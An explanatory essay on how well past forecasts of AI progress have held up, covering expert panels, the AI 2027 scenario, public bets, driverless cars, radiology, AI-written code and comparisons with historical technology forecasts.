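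The respondents' largest error was about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (roughly, the latest month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the AI Digest, which had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion when the real one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it grew 4.8 times. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

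Forecasters overestimated how much the public would worry, perhaps because people who think about AI every day forget how little others think about it. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The actual share was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4%.

These enthusiasts predicted benchmark results much more accurately than the XPT's participants did. But they were forecasting one year ahead rather than almost three, and they had seen two years of rapid progress since ChatGPT, so the comparison does not show that enthusiasts are better forecasters.

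### LEAP and the proofs of 2026

The expert panel LEAP relies less on volunteers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe choosing 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, panellists give a middle estimate and a range, with a 25% chance that the result will fall below the range and a 25% chance that it will fall above. This lets the organisers separate disagreement between panellists from each panellist's own uncertainty. In the first three surveys, disagreement and uncertainty each accounted for about half of the spread in the forecasts.

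In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The median estimate for this happening by 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, but a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and a quarter said less than 30%.

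On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The median panellist had given AI a one in five chance of doing this once in five years, and it did so twice in about fourteen months.

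The question put to the panel is still open, however. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* sets out the conditions in an interview with Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Five specialists would also have to agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have come about without AI. The Clay Institute took seven years after the one earlier solution was published to announce that its author had met the conditions.

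Mayland therefore gave only 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2027 forecast will almost certainly prove right, although the mathematics arrived before then. Other panellists may also have lowered their 2030 forecasts because of the waiting period, so 20% may understate what they expected of AI itself. The waiting period hardly affects the 2040 forecast. If the Clay Institute accepts either proof by then, the median expert's 60% will have a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the most doubtful quarter will score 0.49 or worse.

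Mayland gave a higher figure mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the beginning of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Mayland had to decide whether this was a serious estimate or a boast. A different company solved one, within a few months of the date Hassabis had suggested. An executive's forecast can be informative even though he has an interest in making it.

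LEAP's forecasts of programming ability have also looked low. In its survey of November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The model solved five of only 15 hard problems, so one lucky answer would have added almost seven percentage points, but a forecast for five years ahead still should not have been met within weeks.

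In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, panellists forecast METR's time horizon at the stricter standard of 80% success. The longest such horizon was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

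The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median year was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Unlike in 2022, the superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts. If the 80% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's 50% horizon has recently done, it would have gone from three hours to eight in about five months. METR has since introduced harder tasks, which makes a direct check difficult, but all three dates look too late.

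### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP asked its panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid) as the best description of AI progress. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues treated the average expert's answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance that expert gave to rapid progress. They used this as evidence that experts expect much slower progress than the heads of AI companies do.

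Suppose Ana is certain that progress will be moderate, but answers 23% because she expects that share of her colleagues to call it rapid. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. The organisers penalise the square of each error, so Ben does best by giving the average share he expects. He therefore also answers 23%, although he thinks rapid progress is possible and Ana does not. Some panellists probably also misread the question, and at least one superforecaster said that he had.

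Critics also objected that the scenarios left no option for panellists who expected less progress than the slow one described. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. One of the researchers replied that panellists were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some of them believed the slow scenario had already come true.

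The researchers asked about votes because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario happened, but anyone can count how the panel voted. They corrected the wording after the criticism. The dispute concerns one question out of 18, and the panel's other answers still support the general finding, since its median date of 2050 for AGI is far later than the dates company leaders give. But the 23% is not the experts' probability of rapid progress.

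### Scoring *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, made many predictions that people could check along the way. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded those for 2025, they compared the pace of events with the scenario's. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October, six months after publication, so by that measure events moved at about a third of the predicted speed. The table adds some predictions for 2026.

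| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company at the end of 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| Agents that are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable, in mid-2025 | Correct |
| A lead of three to nine months over rivals in late 2025 | Two months at most |
| China combines its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
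| 80% time horizon of about three working weeks at the end of 2026 | Far behind |

The last row comes from the forecasting model behind the scenario. Three working weeks is about 120 hours, while METR's longest horizon in November was 27 hours, at only 50% success.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure of about 65% of the predicted pace depends on their decision to average within categories, such as revenue and computing power, before averaging overall. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. These figures are higher because almost half of the predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The score for time horizons also depends on which version of the forecast graph is used. Progress ran at 66% of the pace on the graph they originally published, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace on a corrected version.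 The published graph is the fairer test because it was the forecast people saw.

When Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again in August 2026, they put the pace at 70% to 90%. They had dropped some of the older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, so faster progress explains only part of the rise. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not grown in the survey they used. They suspected the survey was a poor measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. In November, they calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. That calculation relies on METR's uncertain estimate for Anthropic.

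All these grades come from people assessing their own forecasts. FutureSearch (2026) provides a useful outside assessment, because its forecasters had studied the group's model before publication and concluded that superhuman programmers would take longer to arrive. A year later, they found many of the scenario's specific predictions "scarily close" to reality, though this was an overall impression rather than a score. The scenario's central prediction, for 2027, is not due yet.

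### Sceptics who named a date

The economist Bryan Caplan is one of the few sceptics who have staked money on a clear test. In January 2023, after ChatGPT scored a D on his labour economics exam, he bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 at even odds that no AI would earn an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent exams by 30 January 2029. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) based his argument on his estimate that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and he thought that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. Barnett wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that Caplan had won 24 bets in a row.

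Three months later, GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had done badly on. It scored 73 out of 100, which earned an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) admitted to "no small dismay". He first suspected that the model had seen the answers in its training data, so he tried it on an exam for a new course. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it got the top mark. Caplan's bet was about six exams, so these two results do not settle it, but he had allowed six years for something that was largely done in a few months.

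Caplan's 95% may still be roughly right for technologies in general, but someone who always doubts new technology can be right that often and still miss every invention that matters. He gave the base rate too much weight when he could have looked at how fast language models were improving.

Barnett has also bet on slower progress. He and Tamay Besiroglu wagered that no more than one of a list of milestones would be reached by the end of 2025, according to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. The list included a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, a robot that could reliably empty a dishwasher, and a self-driving Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. AI reached the Olympiad standard five months before the deadline. Counting wins for "optimists" and "sceptics" can be misleading, because Barnett was more optimistic than Caplan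 but more sceptical than the people who took the other side of this bet.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has done better so far. In December 2024, he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027* lists ten tasks, and Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 91%. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

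Ordinary adults can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film. Others include writing accurate legal briefs, 10,000 lines of bug-free code, books good enough for a Pulitzer prize, and screenplays good enough for an Oscar. The list also includes translating published proofs into a form a computer can check and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize.

Marcus also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged him correct, and thought AI could perhaps do the reading task but not any four. Mathematical results from 2026 have strengthened Brundage's case on proofs and discoveries. But in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, August 2026), the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects rapid progress, still described AI agents' writing as poor. If AI fails at both the books and the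 screenplays, Brundage can win only if it does all eight other tasks, including learning almost any new video game within hours. Marcus could therefore win the bet even if AI does most of the tasks on their list.

### Which way the errors run

Forecasters have most often underestimated how well AI would do on questions that a computer can grade, especially in mathematics, and how much revenue companies would earn. They have overestimated public concern, and their sweeping predictions about what AI would do to work or to human intelligence within a year have done badly. Taylor scored twelve predictions about 2025, most of them public statements by people in or around the field. She judged that nine had failed, or probably failed, because AI did less than predicted, and that only one, her own, had failed because AI did more.

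Among the nine, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, which was too early by less than a year. As Taylor warns, these forecasts have the same selection effect as the early ones, because people who expect little from AI seldom make striking predictions about next year.

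Taylor's list and the XPT sampled different people, so they can differ without contradicting each other. The XPT's organisers put the same questions to every participant, including those with no strong opinion about AI, while Taylor drew on people who had chosen to speak up. A fair summary that allows for both kinds of selection is that AI has progressed faster than most informed people expected in 2022, but more slowly than its loudest supporters said it would.

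The accuracy of forecasts depends as much on which questions are asked as on who answers them. In January 2026 Cotra made two predictions about each of five kinds of task, an easier one that she gave about an 80% chance of coming true by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave about 20%. By August, AI had beaten a Pokémon game and earned perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, including on the hardest problem. It had also proved enough new theorems to meet, at least in spirit, her 20% prediction of a paper fit for a top journal. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and she could not find a clear case of AI planning a child's birthday party. Planned Obsolescence estimates that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead and planning roughly on schedule.

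Cotra notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. The same problem affects every tournament, because organisers need questions with clear answers, and developers can train models most easily where answers are clear. Forecasters therefore probably underestimated progress by more in these records than they would have across everything people hope AI will do.

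Records without probabilities are even harder to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has published about ten predictions a year since 2018 and graded them publicly. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. A 48% success rate would be poor for predictions considered nearly certain but excellent for ones considered unlikely. Because the forecasters never said how confident they were, readers cannot tell from the record whether they expected too much of AI or too little.

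## Why have promises about AI in everyday use so often been late?

Companies and researchers have repeatedly overstated what AI would soon do on roads, in hospitals and in offices, even though forecasters have often underestimated how well it would do on tests. A promise can fail because the AI cannot do the job, does it only years after the deadline, or does it only in some places. It can also fail when the AI works well but customers, insurers and regulators are slow to accept it.

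### Driverless cars

In 2013 Carlos Ghosn, the head of Nissan, committed his company to having autonomous cars ready by 2020 (IEEE Spectrum, *Nissan Says*). General Motors, Toyota, Honda and Google's Waymo also announced self-driving cars for 2020 (Piper, *It’s 2020. Where are our self-driving cars?*, 2020). Ford promised to make a car with no steering wheel or pedals available to taxi companies in high volumes by 2021 (Fox 2 Detroit, *Ford says it will have fully autonomous car by 2021*, 2016).

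Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, has set more deadlines than anyone else. The table gives six of them.

| When | Promise or goal | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Teslas drive 90% of miles themselves | 2016 | Missed |
| October 2015 | A Tesla capable of full autonomy | 2018 | Missed |
| October 2016 | A Tesla crosses the United States with nobody touching the controls | End of 2017 | Missed |
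| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | First rides in June 2025, with safety monitors in the cars |
| April 2025 | Millions of Teslas driving themselves | Second half of 2026 | About 1,500 registered in Texas in November 2026 |
| July 2025 | Robotaxi service for about half the US population | End of 2025 | 59 vehicles in three Texas cities in June 2026 |

Musk told investors in 2019 that he felt "very confident" about the robotaxis, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*. The size of the fleet, 59, is public only because of new Texas rules, the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla robotaxis stall as Musk's self-driving hype hits real-world traffic* (2026) reports. Since 2018 Musk has nearly always put full autonomy less than two years away, so his predictions fail the gap test that most surveys of AI researchers pass. Reuters' *Factbox-Elon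 Musk's late and unfulfilled Tesla promises* (2025) quotes him calling himself "pathologically optimistic" and the "boy who cried FSD" (Tesla's Full Self-Driving software), though he adds that he delivers in the end.

Honda showed that a carmaker could set a realistic date. In 2017 it aimed to sell a car by 2020 that would drive itself in limited conditions and hand control back to the driver when needed. The car arrived in March 2021, about three months late, according to Gizmodo Australia's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?*.

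Driverless cars did arrive, but in a narrower form than most of the promises described. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, just about meeting the popular deadline in that one area. It was giving 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024 and 500,000 less than two years later (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). By September 2026 it had reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo calculates that in 270 million driverless miles its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Tesla has also grown quickly since June. In mid-November, the Texas register of driverless vehicles listed 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymo cars (Teslarati, 2026, *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever*), though a registered car is not necessarily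 carrying passengers.

The promises were wrong about both date and scope. Musk had described a car that would take its owner anywhere while they slept, but robotaxis work only inside fixed zones. Tesla now says that customers' own cars may drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only where its robotaxis already operate, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*.

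The cars also still need people. In California, Waymo's remote staff had to help a car about four times per hundred rides in the third quarter of 2026, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger. Both facts make the service expensive, though neither makes it unsafe, and a service that loses money on its rides will spread slowly.

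### What a demonstration leaves out

Musk did meet one deadline in June 2025, when a Tesla drove itself about 15 miles from the factory to its buyer's home with nobody inside. One such trip is very weak evidence that the car is safe. A car that makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles on average would complete a 15-mile trip without one 98.5% of the time, and a 100-mile demonstration about 90% of the time. At the same rate, Waymo's cars would have made about 33,000 dangerous mistakes over the 33.3 million miles they drove in California in a single quarter.

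Proving that a car is safe therefore takes an enormous amount of driving. If it has an accident of some kind with probability *p* in each mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*, so:

accident-free miles needed for 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ (accidents per mile)

In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles by the end of June 2026. People who predicted that driverless cars would arrive in 2020 were assuming, among other things, that companies could collect this evidence in four or five years with cars that barely existed.

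Neural networks have also been weakest at handling rare events. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, distinguishes interpolation between known examples, which networks did well, from extrapolation beyond them, which they did badly. In one experiment he describes, researchers added an irrelevant sentence to passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Today's models are much harder to confuse that way, but a self-driving car can always meet something that its training data did not contain, and it has to respond. Tesla's robotaxis have come to a halt at roadworks, broken traffic lights and railway crossings, which Musk blamed on "paranoid" programming, according to Auto123's *Tesla’s robotaxis*. Less cautious programming would keep the cars moving but raise the risk of hitting someone.

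A company can lose its whole business to one such event. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and in December 2024 General Motors gave up on robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, as KQED reported. The risk of a similar outcome gives a company good reason to launch slowly, even if its cars are probably safer than human drivers.

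Musk often says his forecasts depend on regulatory approval, and regulators have held Tesla back in California, where its robotaxis still carry a safety driver. But regulation can't explain much of the shortfall in Texas, where Waymo had more than 600 vehicles registered in June 2026 and Tesla had 59 under the same rules.

Ford blamed the technology for its missed deadline. It had invested in the startup Argo AI in 2017 and expected to sell driverless cars by 2021, according to Smart Cities Dive. When Ford closed Argo in October 2022, its chief executive, Jim Farley, said the field still lacked cheap and reliable sensors, software that could run on a car's limited computing power, and networks that drove more safely than people in complicated cities. The Robot Report quotes him calling self-driving perhaps "the toughest technical problem of our time". Farley also said that profitable driverless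 cars at scale were "a long way off", as Fortune (2022) reported. He was too pessimistic about scale, since Waymo was giving half a million rides a week less than four years later, but he may still be right about profit. Musk does not expect Tesla's robotaxis to make a profit before 2027.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, a period that ended in November 2026.

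Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Steve Lohr reported in The New York Times in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. That September, Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, they would now be missing about five years' worth of new specialists.

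Part of the forecast was right. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, and some clearly help. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to sort mammograms found 29% more cancers than those who did not, with 44% less reading. But most of the cleared models detect only one or a few conditions in one kind of scan, so a hospital would need dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work. A model can also lose much of its accuracy on images from another hospital's machines.

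Hinton also treated a job as though it were a single task. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI read all the images instantly, the other 64% of the work would remain, so each radiologist could do at most about 1.56 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.64). That large gain wouldn't eliminate the profession. It may not even shrink it, because doctors order more scans when scans become quicker and cheaper.

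Liability also delays adoption. Hospitals want a named doctor to answer for a missed tumour, and some insurers cover only diagnoses that a doctor has reviewed. A model that reads X-rays better than most radiologists may therefore save them less time than one would expect from its accuracy.

Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. That is a reasonable defence of his view of the technology, but not of his advice about training, because the need for radiologists also depends on the other work they do.

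### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within twelve. He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program was for and how to design it.

The first deadline passed in September. In October Amodei said that the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. It had not come true for code in general, so Taylor was right to count it as a failure. Google, which had good reason to adopt the tools early, put its own share of AI-written code at "well over 30%" in April 2025. A study by Daniotti and colleagues in *Science* estimated that at the end of 2024 AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions by American contributors to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

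Unlike Hinton's prediction, Amodei's failed even though the capability was nearly there. By December 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so for them he was at most about a year early. His mistake was to describe what was about to happen in his own company as though it would happen everywhere at once. Change takes longer at a bank or a hospital, which has old systems, security rules and staff who have to learn the new tools.

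Even if the forecast had come true on time, it would also have meant less than many listeners assumed. A programmer who works 40 hours a week might spend 12 of them writing code. If AI writes 90% of that code, it saves her 10.8 hours, but she might need three extra hours to check the results. She would still do most of her job herself, and would finish the same work in 32.2 hours, about 1.24 times as fast as before.

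### What developers felt and what METR measured

People who use AI at work may not be the best judges of how much it helps. In 2025, METR tested this with 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their own large, mature projects for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

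Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took them 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. The economists and AI specialists whom METR asked for forecasts were even further off, predicting time savings of nearly 40%.

The programmers had much knowledge of their projects that the AI lacked, and they accepted fewer than half of its suggestions, so they spent a lot of time reading and correcting code that they then threw away. Using AI may also have felt easier than writing the code themselves, and people can mistake ease for speed. The sample was small, and the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The result applied only to the tools of early 2025, on work that suited them badly. Critics of AI who still cite it as a measure of today's tools make the same sort of mistake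 as enthusiasts who cite a demonstration.

In METR's next experiment, which began in August 2025, programmers from the first study finished tasks about 18% faster with AI instead of slower, and new recruits finished about 4% faster, though both margins of error included zero. Both estimates were probably too low, because 30% to 50% of the participants said they had left out some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

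METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic suggests that the gain is now large, but people's impressions are still poor evidence of its size. In 2025 the programmers were wrong even about whether there was a gain or a loss. Passing an automatic test also doesn't guarantee that AI-written code is good enough to use. In March 2026 METR showed the maintainers of several software projects some AI-written fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-Bench Verified, and the maintainers would have rejected about half.

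### The first-step fallacy and Mitchell's diagnosis

The optimists in all three cases had seen AI do something impressive and assumed that the rest would follow. Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. The monkey is closer to the Moon, but it can't get there by climbing trees.

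*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives three modern examples. People described Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM's Watson as a first step into a new era of computing, and GPT-3 as a step toward general intelligence. The first two led to little. GPT-3 led, through larger models and further training, to agents that finish several days' work on their own. So knowing about the fallacy helps us recognize a bad argument, but not predict which first steps will lead to further progress. To judge that, it helps to check whether the measure that matters keeps improving after the first success, as Waymo's ride numbers and METR's time horizons did for years.

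Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, treats the first-step fallacy as part of a larger mistake, the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a single continuum. This belief is the first of four fallacies she blames for overconfidence about AI. Her objection to it was strong in 2021, because a program that played Go could do nothing else. It is weaker now that a single model can write software, prove theorems and discuss medical cases. But skill at one of these tasks is still weak evidence of skill at running a project.

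Her second fallacy is the belief that the same tasks are easy or hard for people and machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that it was easier to make computers play draughts than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He explained that those abilities had evolved over a billion years, so people do not notice how difficult they are. The AI researcher Andrew Ng overlooked this in 2016 when he suggested that AI could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second, a category that includes most of driving.

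This second point now applies to fewer tasks, but it has not been refuted. Mitchell gave conversation as an example of something easy for people and hard for machines, and machines now converse fluently. Yet in August 2026, when AI had earned perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, Ajeya Cotra still judged it far from able to organise a wedding, which is the sort of contrast Moravec had in mind.

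The third fallacy is treating the name of a program or benchmark as evidence of what a machine can do. In 1976 Drew McDermott complained that researchers would label part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understood. He suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it understood. Mitchell applies the point to benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension", on which models beat people by exploiting patterns in the questions. This warning has lasted best, and it also applies to products. For years Tesla has sold software called Full Self-Driving that requires drivers to watch the road.

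The fourth is the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain and can exist without a body. Recent progress has weakened this part of her diagnosis most, since systems with no bodies do advanced mathematics and a great deal of office work. A defender could reply that these systems learned from the writing of people who have bodies, but even if so, that no longer gives much reason to expect AI to fail at intellectual work.

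Mitchell also thought that AI's cycle of booms and winters was likely to continue. No winter has come in the more than five years since, but she gave no date, so her forecast could still prove right.

### How quickly the gap is closing

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test AI on 240 complete, paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. The average project had taken a professional about 29 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The judges catch failures that an automatic test might miss, such as a video that stops halfway or a building that looks different in each drawing.

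In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Very few measures of real work have moved that far in thirteen months, and anyone who used the 2.5% to argue that AI was useless for paid work had to drop the argument within about a year. A client who gave Fable every project would still have to reject about 59 in every 100. That is a poor success rate for a freelancer, but Fable is cheap, and clients who can spot bad work quickly may already find it worthwhile.

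In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks that its own staff do and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%, even though the two score roughly the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

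An average of 82% with no task up to standard means the work was mostly right but still needed a knowledgeable person to finish it. The models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and were poor at identifying which findings mattered. A manager can't simply hand over such a task, because finding what is missing may take nearly as long as doing the work.

The two results suggest that AI is catching up fastest on self-contained projects with a clear brief, and more slowly where the worker has to decide what is important. Having AI check the work would not yet solve the problem either, because the models Epoch AI tested rated their own output above better work by people.

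## How do forecasts of AI compare with forecasts of other technologies?

Forecasters of other technologies are often wrong too, so AI's missed deadlines are a sign of unusual overconfidence only if AI forecasters have done worse than others. Several researchers have compared old technology forecasts with what happened.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions from that period with what happened. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, tested the best-known list in the field, the 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Eight experts rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (an absurdity), and Albright counted those that averaged 2 or lower as accurate. The experts rated cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers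 throughout business well, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives poorly.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) paid more attention to dates in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They allowed an error of up to 30% of the forecast's length in either direction, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 passed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Mullins (2018) applied the same rule in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* to sixteen reports on subjects such as population, economics, energy and technology.

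*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines 81 predictions about 2020 from five writers of the 1990s, one of whom made his in an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology worked, was on sale or was in trial use anywhere in the world, and could give partial credit.

| Forecasts | Test | Success rate |
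|---|---|---|
| American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way | Under 50% |
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | Judges' average of 2 or better | About 45% |
| 300 technology forecasts | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| 423 forecasts on many subjects, ten or more years ahead | The same | 36% |
| 81 military technologies for 2020 | Exists somewhere by 2020 | 76% |

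The 76% does not show that military forecasters are better than others, because Kott and Perconti left out vague statements, removed the forecasters' caveats and did not penalise a technology for arriving early. A 1996 prediction for 2020 that came true in 2005 would pass their test but fail the 30% rule, which would require it to come true between about 2013 and 2027. Comparisons within a single study are safer, because the same people applied the same rule throughout.

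About 48% of the State of AI Report's own yearly predictions came true, which is well within the range of these figures, although the predictions covered only the year ahead. Early AI researchers did much worse. They made eight dated forecasts that can be scored, and none came true on time.

AI forecasters were not alone in being overconfident. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, estimated how confident Kahn and Wiener were in their list of 100 innovations. They gave a second list of "less likely" innovations chances of between 17% and 83%, so they must have given those on the first list more than 83%. If they gave each innovation on the first list an 85% chance, and 45% of them came true, their Brier score was 0.41, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

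### Which findings apply to AI?

Forecasts about computers seem to be more accurate than other technology forecasts. Albright's judges rated about 80% of forecasts on computing and communications accurate, but no more than half in any other field. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 87% for technologies that collect, process or send information and 65% for weapons, armour and vehicles. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 4% of the time, however they counted the half marks. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate, but could not explain why. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had statistically significant effects in their study, so it provides the weakest support of the three. Mullins did not score computing separately.

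Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computers had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable for years, so forecasters could extend the trend. That supports forecasts of chip prices or METR's time horizons much more than it supports a date for AGI, because in 1967 nobody had measured a trend that led to human-level thinking, and people still disagree about whether today's trends do.

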